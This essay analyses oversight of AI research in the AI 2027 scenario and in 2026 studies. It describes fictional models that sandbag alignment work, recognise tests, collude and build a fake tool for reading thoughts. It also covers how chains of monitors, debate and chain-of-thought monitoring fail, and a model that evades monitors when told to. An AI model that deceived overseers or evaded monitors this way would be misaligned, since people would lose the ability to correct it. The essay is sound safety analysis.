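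In January, OpenBrain's staff can do all of this, because most of the scientists still have better research taste than Agent-2, and taste covers both interpreting results and choosing questions. By March, staff who check execution have to find faults in the work of a better programmer than themselves. *AI 2027* describes Agent-3 in April as smarter than most, but not all, people at machine learning. The best researchers keep some advantage in taste until Agent-4 arrives in September.

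Limited research taste therefore makes people worse at judging research as well as doing it. Someone who can't tell which of two experiments will be more informative also can't tell whether an AI chose the right one. Seeing the results helps only a little, because nobody learns what the other experiment would have shown.

In June, researchers often hear that the AIs tested their idea in depth three weeks ago and found it unpromising. A good idea can fail because someone tested it badly, but researchers can't easily challenge the result. They would have to know whether the test was large enough, whether the AI copies tuned the new method as carefully as the old one, and whether a failure in a small model means much for a large one. They could ask for another test, but it would use scarce chips, and the same copies would probably run it.

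The AI copies would also usually be right, so a sensible researcher would soon stop objecting. If the copies consistently dismissed one kind of good idea, the mistake could last a long time. OpenBrain could look for such mistakes by retesting a random sample of rejected ideas. If one in ten rejections were wrong, 20 reliable retests would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. But OpenBrain would need a competent tester that didn't share the copies' blind spots.

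### How training can reward convincing work

*AI 2027* traces the problem to how OpenBrain trains its models. Training strengthens whatever behaviour gets high scores, and the scores depend on what the evaluators can check. On well-defined machine learning tasks, researchers can easily tell honest answers from dishonest ones, so training makes Agent-3 more honest there. On other questions, an honest answer and a merely convincing one score the same, and if the convincing answer is easier to produce, training will favour it. The model's work on these questions, where people have to trust the model, can then look better and better without improving.

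Agent-3 uses some of the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. These incidents become rarer during training, but OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

A simple calculation shows how far apparent and real quality can separate. Suppose each piece of work gets a score equal to its real quality plus a misleading part that the evaluator can't detect. Both parts vary independently in a bell curve, with standard deviations *q* for real quality and *m* for the misleading part. If a piece of work scores above average, the share of its lead that reflects real quality is, on average:

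*q*² / (*q*² + *m*²)

The table applies this to a company that generates 1,000 pieces of work and picks the highest-scoring one. It gives the winner's lead over an average piece in standard deviations of real quality.

| Variation in the misleading part | How much better the winner looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Same as real quality | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Three times real quality | 10.2 | 1.0 |

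The winner is better than average in every row, so rewarding apparent quality still does some good. But as the misleading part grows, the winner looks more impressive while its real quality falls. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell which row applies to her.

People can also extend trust from work they can check to work they can't. OpenBrain's leaders become more willing to defer to Agent-3 as it builds a strong record on short-term decisions. That record is weak evidence that its advice is good when the effects are hard to evaluate, and in those cases Agent-3 still tends to tell people what they want to hear.

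Kokotajlo and Lifland give a more extreme example in a footnote to the race ending. Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results whenever the staff test it on cases where they already know the answer, so they can't discover through these tests that it falsely reports the model's thoughts as harmless.

### Why safety research suffers most

In the scenario, OpenBrain can check much of its research into more capable models by training a model and measuring its performance. Safety research rarely has such a clear test. A method could reduce the number of lies researchers catch either by making the model honest or by making it better at hiding its dishonesty. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how the model behaves when it's confident that nobody can catch it.

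This is why the silo's alignment research has to wait for human judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain got into trouble partly because it trusted Agent-3's research too much. Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at making models more capable, because it has had much less training in it and alignment is harder to train. It has also learned to agree with the prevailing view at OpenBrain, which favours optimism and denounces "doomerism".

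More copies of Agent-3 wouldn't remove that limit, but they could speed up capability research, so the gap between what OpenBrain can build and what it can safely control would grow.

### Where people can check work they couldn't produce

The argument is weaker where checking research takes less skill than producing it. Mathematics offers the clearest examples, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

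In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it provided a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

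People can know that a Lean proof is valid without following the argument. They only have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted to prove. One of the papers takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced. The theorem's statement in Lean is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for trickery.

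A later result was even harder for its judges to follow. In November, five physicists accepted OpenAI's claim that its model had proved the mathematical consistency of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. If they matched the theorem to the problem correctly, they had good reason to accept work they couldn't have produced or fully followed.

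But a Lean proof verifies only the Lean version of an argument. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The team reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the Lean code often imposed stronger conditions than the corresponding results in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Mathematicians could therefore trust the result and still learn a faulty argument from the paper.

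### What reviewers found without formal proofs

About 216 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release lacked a complete Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after publication because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the issues in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals.

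Seventeen papers out of 722 is a small number, and Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics. But the overall error rate was unknown because nobody had thoroughly checked the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

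Errors can also spread from one result to another. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation of a certain type has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote about the proof.

Some experts couldn't judge OpenAI's papers by reading them. One senior mathematician told Melissa Lee that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, Information Age, 2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him. These reactions don't show that the proofs are wrong, since an expert who relies on the writing could reject a correct proof as easily as accept a false one.

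Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or worth having. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had found existing solutions that the person running the list of problems didn't know about. A formal check of those proofs wouldn't have shown that the problems had already been solved.

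AI may already be making some of the judgments about which questions are worth asking. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of the October problems itself, because the problems were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

### Replications and predictions

AI research seldom produces results that anyone could prove in Lean. People can sometimes replicate an experiment instead, which could expose invented data or a lucky result. They can also ask an AI to predict the outcomes of experiments before running them, then count how often it is right, even if they don't understand its reasoning.

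Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest both as ways to train research taste. They also suggest taking a model whose knowledge stops six months ago and asking it to pick the most promising breakthroughs since then. The same exercises could help people judge a model's taste, provided they kept some of the answers out of its training.

A successful replication shows that a result recurs, but not that it supports the conclusion drawn from it. A prediction is useful only if the outcome arrives while people can still act on it.

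Fast research helps with that timing. At a multiplier of 50, progress that would have taken human researchers two years takes about two weeks, so OpenBrain could check some long-term predictions much sooner than today's companies can. But by then it could have started training another model based on the AI's advice.

### Two projects without a clear measure of success

Evidence from open-ended AI research is more limited. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional money for chips.

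The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 out of 6, because the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had written code to reproduce every result, so someone who only replicated the experiments could have concluded that the research was sound.

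The agents' worst mistakes were the kind that could lead an agent to wrongly report that an idea is unpromising. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader who saw only the conclusion might have abandoned a good line of research.

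The experiment also provides some evidence that judging research is easier than doing it. The agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the most serious ones among minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

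The human judges had a great advantage because they had spent months on the same questions and were assessing research worse than their own. At OpenBrain, nobody will have answered Agent-4's questions beforehand, and the reviewers will be weaker researchers than Agent-4.

The test had only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, and they plan further tests with newer models. The results are good evidence that agents in mid-2026 lacked important research judgement, but little evidence of how well people would judge agents whose research judgement was better than their own.

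### How reliably experts judge

Experts often disagree even about research at their own level. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Adding reviewers would average out some of this disagreement but wouldn't correct a mistake that nearly all of them made.

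Experiments with earlier language models support the scenario's claim about training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, then asked people to judge their answers within a few minutes. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming problems. This is weaker evidence about careful experts, who might have caught more of the mistakes with more time.

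People can also learn from systems far better than themselves. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) identified concepts used by AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. They showed four top grandmasters the program's moves in positions that illustrated those concepts. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. This suggests that people can recover some ability to judge a superhuman system, though the study included only four players.

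Chess is an unusually favourable case for learning from a stronger system, because experts can trust that a strange move is good if the program keeps winning. They can also study the same program for years. OpenBrain's researchers would have no measure as clear as winning for much of Agent-4's work, and within weeks Agent-4 is planning its successor.

### Whether the AIs would acquire research taste

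The difficulty of judging research also makes it unclear how OpenBrain could train a superhuman researcher. If its evaluators can't tell excellent research from research that only looks excellent, training might produce a persuasive but mediocre researcher. People's research taste would then remain valuable for longer than it does in the scenario, although they might not realise it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. They give a 55% chance that it lacks some research skills because its training didn't teach them, so OpenBrain has to build new exercises. In the remaining 30%, the gap is a scientific problem that better exercises alone won't solve. One possible reason is that research is much harder to evaluate than code.

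They also point out that a superhuman coder must already have overcome some of this difficulty, because good coding also requires judgement that is hard to score. A program can pass every test and still be insecure or fail to do what the scientist intended. The methods that taught the model this judgement might work for research too. In *AI 2027*, the models have become good enough by March to judge more subjective things, such as the quality of finished work, and OpenBrain uses those verdicts in training.

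This is plausible for capability research, because OpenBrain eventually finds out whether a new method produces a better model, and those results can correct the AI evaluators' mistakes. Anthropic's comparisons of its models' research decisions with its staff's also suggest that research taste can improve quickly. But the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found show that it was still a serious weakness in mid-2026.

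Errors in safety research are not corrected as dependably as errors in capabilities research. The same training could therefore make Agent-4 better than anyone at making models more capable, while teaching it to produce safety research that only looks good. OpenBrain's staff could be right to trust its advice on training Agent-5 to perform well but wrong to trust it on whether Agent-5 is safe to use.

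## Handing the checking to other AI systems

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff can read only a tiny share of the research and can't fully judge what they do read, so they hand most of the checking to AI models. Agent-2 monitors Agent-3 from April 2027, Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 from September, and the staff read their reports.

An older model is a sensible monitor because it is less capable of deceiving people and OpenBrain has known it for longer. Agent-2 is also mostly aligned. But an older monitor is always a weaker researcher than the model it watches, so it has the same trouble people do in judging work better than its own.

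### How Agent-2 checks Agent-3

Agent-2 and several weaker models read Agent-3's output for obvious trouble, such as code that would let it escape from the company's servers. Agent-2 can also test some work it can't follow. It asks a copy of Agent-3 to carry out a complicated experiment, wipes that copy's memory, and then presents the same experiment as an abstract problem. If the results differ, Agent-2 reports this to a person. It can also ask Agent-3 to evaluate one plan twice, attributing it first to OpenBrain and then to a competitor.

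These comparisons can expose an answer that depends on who seems to be asking. They won't reveal a mistake that Agent-3 makes every time.

OpenBrain also uses probes, which search the model's internal activity for patterns associated with bad behaviour, and honeypots, which are staged situations where the model seems to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed. By April, though, the models can guess that OpenBrain uses honeypots.

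Agent-2's help keeps the human workload manageable, but it widens the gap in ability between Agent-3 and its supervisors. Agent-2 is a weaker model than Agent-3, while a few people at OpenBrain are still better than Agent-3 at machine learning.

### Why the chain gets weaker

The gap in ability between the monitor and the model it checks grows as research speeds up. By the scenario's multipliers, about half a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress separates the arrivals of Agent-2 and Agent-3, and nearly five years' worth separates those of Agent-3 and Agent-4. OpenBrain keeps training Agent-3, the monitor, in the meantime, so it doesn't fall behind by the full amount, but Agent-4 is still far more capable.

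Agent-3 also can't read Agent-4's reasoning. Agent-4's neuralese is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people, so Agent-3 has to monitor Agent-4 mostly through its code, results and explanations.

Agent-3 learned in training to do what looks good to OpenBrain. It has no plan to protect Agent-4, but it runs the alignment tests without thinking carefully about whether they give people an accurate picture. The tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well.

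Real evaluators face a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the research organisation Apollo Research spent three days testing Astra, which was released in September 2026. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed that it was aware of being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

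In the scenario, the monitors also help to train the model they watch. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade Agent-4's behaviour, and OpenBrain uses the grades as a training signal. Agent-4 therefore gets a lot of practice at earning Agent-3's approval. OpenBrain is left hoping that Agent-4 can oversee itself, but this self-oversight quietly fails. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that a more careful setup might have solved the problem, but they don't describe one.

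Cost becomes a problem in the race ending, where Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than either Agent-3 or Agent-4. OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor, so Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. The methods behind Agent-5 could make Agent-3 cheaper too, but Agent-3 doesn't understand them well enough to apply them. Asking Agent-4 or Agent-5 to apply them would defeat the purpose, because the models under suspicion would be building their own monitor.

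By November in AI 2027's race ending, OpenBrain uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to watch Agent-5. Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 has designed much of the monitoring system. The number of monitors is therefore a poor guide to how much protection OpenBrain has.

### What the monitors still catch

The monitors produce warnings. Agent-3's tests and the probes supply the evidence for the September memo. In the race ending, the weaker models can read most of Agent-4's research, understand some of it and flag some of its lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more memos, which the company ignores.

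Management is therefore partly responsible for the failure. The monitors may also work better in the story than they would in reality. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4 scheming.

The main weakness of the warnings is that the probes sometimes go off when nothing is wrong, and OpenBrain can't rule out that every warning is a false alarm. AI companies in the scenario already had lie detectors for their models but ignored them because of the many false alarms.

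At OpenBrain's scale, even an accurate monitor would have this problem. Agent-4's copies do 45 million working days of thinking every day. Suppose the monitor checks one report for each of those working days, and one report in a million is harmful. Suppose also that it flags 90% of the harmful reports and wrongly flags one harmless report in 1,000. It would raise about 40 true alarms and 45,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

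If each alarm took an hour to investigate, 200 people working ten-hour days could investigate 2,000 alarms a day. To stay within that limit, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one in 22,500 harmless reports. OpenBrain's executives can therefore reasonably doubt any single alarm. The researchers' case is stronger because they combine the alarms with experiments showing that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming if it were happening.

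### Whether coverage or ability is the tighter limit

In September, Agent-3 monitors go over every line of code. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate that 1% of OpenBrain's computing power would cover a tenth of Agent-4's processing is one case of a general formula:

coverage = *b* / (*c* × *u*)

Here *b* is the share of the company's computing power used for monitoring, and *u* is the share used to run the monitored copies. *c* is the computing power the monitor needs, relative to the monitored model, to process the same amount of material. In their estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland set *b* at 1%, *c* at 0.1 and *u* at 100%. Setting *u* at 100% would leave no chips for experiments, training or even the monitor.

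The table also uses the research copies' actual share of 6%. One row adds Dean's 27% for generating training data, in case Agent-4 does that work too.

| What the monitor watches | Monitor's cost (watched model = 1) | Coverage with 1% of computing power | Share needed to cover everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies using all the chips | 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| Research copies (6%) | 0.1 | all | 0.6% |
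| Research and data generation (33%) | 0.1 | 30% | 3.3% |
| Research copies (6%) | 1 | 17% | 6% |
| Research copies (6%) | 2 | 8% | 12% |

OpenBrain could therefore watch all of its research copies with 0.6% of its computing power, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 1%. The last row is closer to the situation in the race ending, where the old models need more computing power to run than the new one. Watching every copy would then take twice as many chips as the research itself. That is a lot of computing power, but the company could provide it if it took the danger seriously.

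The monitor's ability limits oversight more than the share of processing it checks does. Checking all of the processing instead of a tenth could catch up to ten times as many harmful acts, but only kinds that the monitor recognises. Much of the extra processing would also be neuralese that Agent-3 can't interpret.

OpenAI's experience supports the same conclusion. The company monitors all of Astra's work that involves tools, such as running code, both internally and for customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the external monitoring comes at "significant compute cost". Although coverage has increased, the overview also says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

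### Supervising a stronger model

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger systems. In one such method, debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in an argument without help, but the opposing debater has a reason to point it out.

Debate works only if the debaters really oppose each other. AI 2027 assumes that the copies of Agent-4 act almost as one, so two of them could agree to mislead the judge. OpenBrain sometimes uses debate when it evaluates Agent-4, but the scenario doesn't report whether this helps.

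Another method, weak-to-strong training, trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor. If the strong model already has the right concept, imperfect labels could be enough to teach the model to use it. But the model could also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the two models the training closes. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 81% after training on the supervisor's labels instead, it has closed 70% of the gap. Anthropic's agents reached 97% on this measure. Calculating it requires correct answers, which OpenBrain lacks for much of Agent-4's work.

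OpenBrain uses weak-to-strong methods on Agent-3 with some success. The methods help give Agent-3 the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, but later training on difficult tasks distorts that identity.

### Four oversight games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how a monitor's chances of success change as the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight. Every model played both roles against the others.

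They scored the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Houdini's rating at a game is *H* and the Guard's is *G*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Each model had separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They fitted lines showing how much general ability helped each side, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger than the first Guard.

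| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Side that gains more from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden killer | 13.5% | Guard |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after reading a debate | 51.7% | Guard |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Guard |

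Debate has the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Better judges got better results on three of the four sets of questions, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them on the main set. These findings are encouraging, but they don't help much when the judge is 400 points behind.

The estimates allow for a chain of monitors like OpenBrain's, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each step is easier when the gap between the two models is smaller, but every step has to succeed.

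In one of their examples, the final Houdini is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability and 300 points ahead at the game, and extra ability helps both sides equally. By their formula, the first Guard has a 15% chance of stopping it directly. Adding models in between raises that chance only slightly. With one, each step has a 43% chance, so the chance that both succeed is 18%. With two, each step has a 55% chance, but the chance that all three succeed is 16%.

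The calculation also assumes that a model is trustworthy once its own overseer has succeeded. That assumption fails at Agent-3 in OpenBrain's chain, because Agent-3 is more inclined to please people than to inform them, even though it isn't trying to deceive the company. Adding more models between Agent-3 and Agent-4 wouldn't fix that.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of OpenBrain's chances. The games are simple, and the models deceived their opponents because Engels and colleagues told them to. The 10% for Backdoor Code also relies on extending the fitted lines. In the actual games, even the strongest Houdinis didn't succeed much more than half the time against the weakest Guards.

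Of the four games, reading code for hidden changes is the most like the work of OpenBrain's Agent-3 monitors, and it is the only one where extra ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot.

### Monitors with the same blind spots

The Elo method can't show whether a model is especially bad at catching another model like itself, because it gives each Guard a single rating against all opponents. This matters at OpenBrain, where Agent-4 starts out as a copy of Agent-3 and probably shares some of its blind spots.

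Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful acts. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss the same act only 4% of the time. That rises to 12% if the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, and to 20% if the monitors are identical. More copies of Agent-3 would therefore increase coverage but might barely improve detection.

Evidence from real projects is suggestive at best. The copies of Claude that reviewed the Bun translation missed another copy's placeholder number. The tests missed it too, and a different model or a person might have done no better.

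A monitor from another company might share fewer blind spots with OpenBrain's own models. But OpenBrain would have to show the monitor its most secret research, and by September a competitor's model would be even further behind Agent-4 than Agent-3 is.

### Reading a model's reasoning

A weaker monitor has a better chance of catching sabotage if it can read the stronger model's chain of thought. If the finished code shows that an experiment failed, the reasoning may also show that the failure was deliberate.

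An ordinary language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it produces the next token. To reason for longer, it has to write intermediate results in words and read them back. If it chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each token carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits of information. Neuralese could carry more than 1,000 times as much, which makes it attractive to developers, but a monitor that reads text would be unable to interpret it.

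*AI 2027* acknowledges that its story would be considerably more optimistic if the first models to automate AI research still reasoned in mostly faithful English. It also notes that companies could lose readable reasoning without adopting neuralese, for example by training models to make their chains of thought look nice.

In mid-2025, researchers from several laboratories, including Jakub Pachocki and others from OpenAI, argued in a position paper that monitoring the chain of thought was valuable but "fragile". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* mentioned the paper when Astra's results came out a little over a year later.

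The chain of thought doesn't have to describe everything that happens inside the model. OpenAI distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately the text reflects the model's computation, from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can use the text to work out what the model is doing. The company measures monitorability because it considers complete faithfulness unnecessary and perhaps impossible to measure.

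In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) created a set of tests for this. In some, they add a hint to a task and ask the monitor whether the hint changed the model's answer. In others, the monitor must work out which steps the model took or whether it cheated. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. Random guessing scores 0.25. Guan and colleagues found that models generally become easier to monitor when they write longer chains of thought.

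A high score may still not be enough for OpenBrain. The monitor that raised 45,000 false alarms a day would score about 0.90.

### What changed with Astra

OpenAI ran these tests on Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, much like Agent-3 watching Agent-4. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol and varied what the monitor could see.

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
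| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths |
| Actions and final output only | Easier to monitor |
| Everything | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. These often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed. But in a test of destructive actions and another using health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when their chains of thought were equally long.

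The improvement in the second row is less reassuring than it looks. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying less hard to hide them.

Astra can also do much more without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens one of the main reasons for relying on the chain of thought, which is that difficult tasks force a model to write its reasoning down.

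Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reports that the score for this ability rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. This is undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning can make it less trustworthy. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the danger may mostly involve tasks it can do without much written reasoning.

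OpenAI still considers Astra safe to release because it follows safety restrictions more often than Sol and because the worrying findings come largely from tests in which people told it to evade monitors. The second reason does not cover the standard tests, where Astra's chain of thought was also harder to monitor even though nobody asked it to hide anything.

The evidence for better alignment has a related weakness. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra writes down much less. OpenBrain faces the same uncertainty in April, when it records fewer lies from Agent-3.

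The cause of the change is still unclear. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

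OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. This control grew during training and rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning. If OpenAI is right, avoiding neuralese may not be enough to keep reasoning readable, because ordinary gains in ability could also make it less readable.

*Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the results, predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably fail to do the job companies now give it. That forecast is confident for one based on a comparison of only two models, and OpenAI is looking for ways to reverse the trend. But OpenAI expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it won't accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that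 a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations.

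## Deciding in time when a week holds a year of progress

A monitor's warning helps only if someone acts on it soon enough. Companies and governments tend to schedule their decisions by the calendar. A board meets every quarter, auditors come once a year, and an inquiry takes a couple of weeks. These intervals stay the same when research speeds up, so the company changes more between decisions.

Suppose a committee spends two weeks investigating a worrying test result. With a research multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes three weeks' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time, and the committee's findings still describe the current model reasonably well. With a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about two years' worth, and an equally careful investigation may describe a model that the company has since changed drastically.

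| Interval | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night (8 hours) | 12 hours | 3 days | 17 days |
| Week | 1.5 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 year |
| Two-week inquiry | 3 weeks | nearly 5 months | 2 years |
| Quarter between board meetings | 4.5 months | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Year between audits | 1.5 years | 10 years | 50 years |

A board that met quarterly at a multiplier of 1.5 would have to meet about every two weeks at 10 and every three days at 50 to keep the amount of progress between meetings the same.

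The table overstates the problem in some ways. It counts only algorithmic progress. At a multiplier of 50, only about one year of overall AI progress would happen during a two-week inquiry. The figures for longer intervals also leave out diminishing returns, which would probably keep OpenBrain from making 50 years' worth of progress between two annual audits.

From June, OpenBrain mostly keeps training the models it already has, so they change all the time. If it trained each new model from scratch, the long training runs would give a slow committee more time to decide.

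At 50 times human speed, every copy of Agent-4 gets nearly two years of thinking time during a two-week inquiry, however much diminishing returns slow research. Even if research had stalled completely, the copies could use that time to prepare their answers or hide evidence.

### From the first warning to the vote

*AI 2027* dates the decisions of autumn 2027 only by month. Agent-4 arrives in September and the Oversight Committee votes in October, so the two events are at most two months apart and perhaps only a few weeks.

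Agent-3 notices the anomalies first. Any one of them could be harmless, because AI work is full of prompts that improve results for no obvious reason. The alignment researchers see a pattern and decide to circulate a memo, although they have no proof. Agent-4 continues the research and its plans for Agent-5, while withholding effort from the small part of alignment research that could expose it. Its copies also monitor the company's network for suspicious traffic, so Agent-4 could presumably learn about the memo as soon as the researchers sent it.

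In a series of tense meetings, the safety team then asks OpenBrain's leaders to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. Agent-4 keeps running while they argue, so delay favors those who want to continue.

In October, a whistleblower ends the deadlock by leaking the memo. Members of Congress send subpoenas to officials, executives and alignment researchers. European leaders hold summits and demand a pause. Only the White House can make OpenBrain stop. It can set up the Oversight Committee simply by amending its existing contract with the company. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off when employees protest.

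The committee has to settle a technical dispute that has divided OpenBrain's own experts. The worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

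The vote is 6–4 in both endings of AI 2027, so two members changing their minds would reverse the result. In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 becomes more cautious, and its 300,000 copies, now thinking 60 times as fast as people, have Agent-5 ready by November. OpenBrain soon gives Agent-5 more autonomy, with the committee's enthusiastic support. One reason is that the committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, although it had voted the month before.

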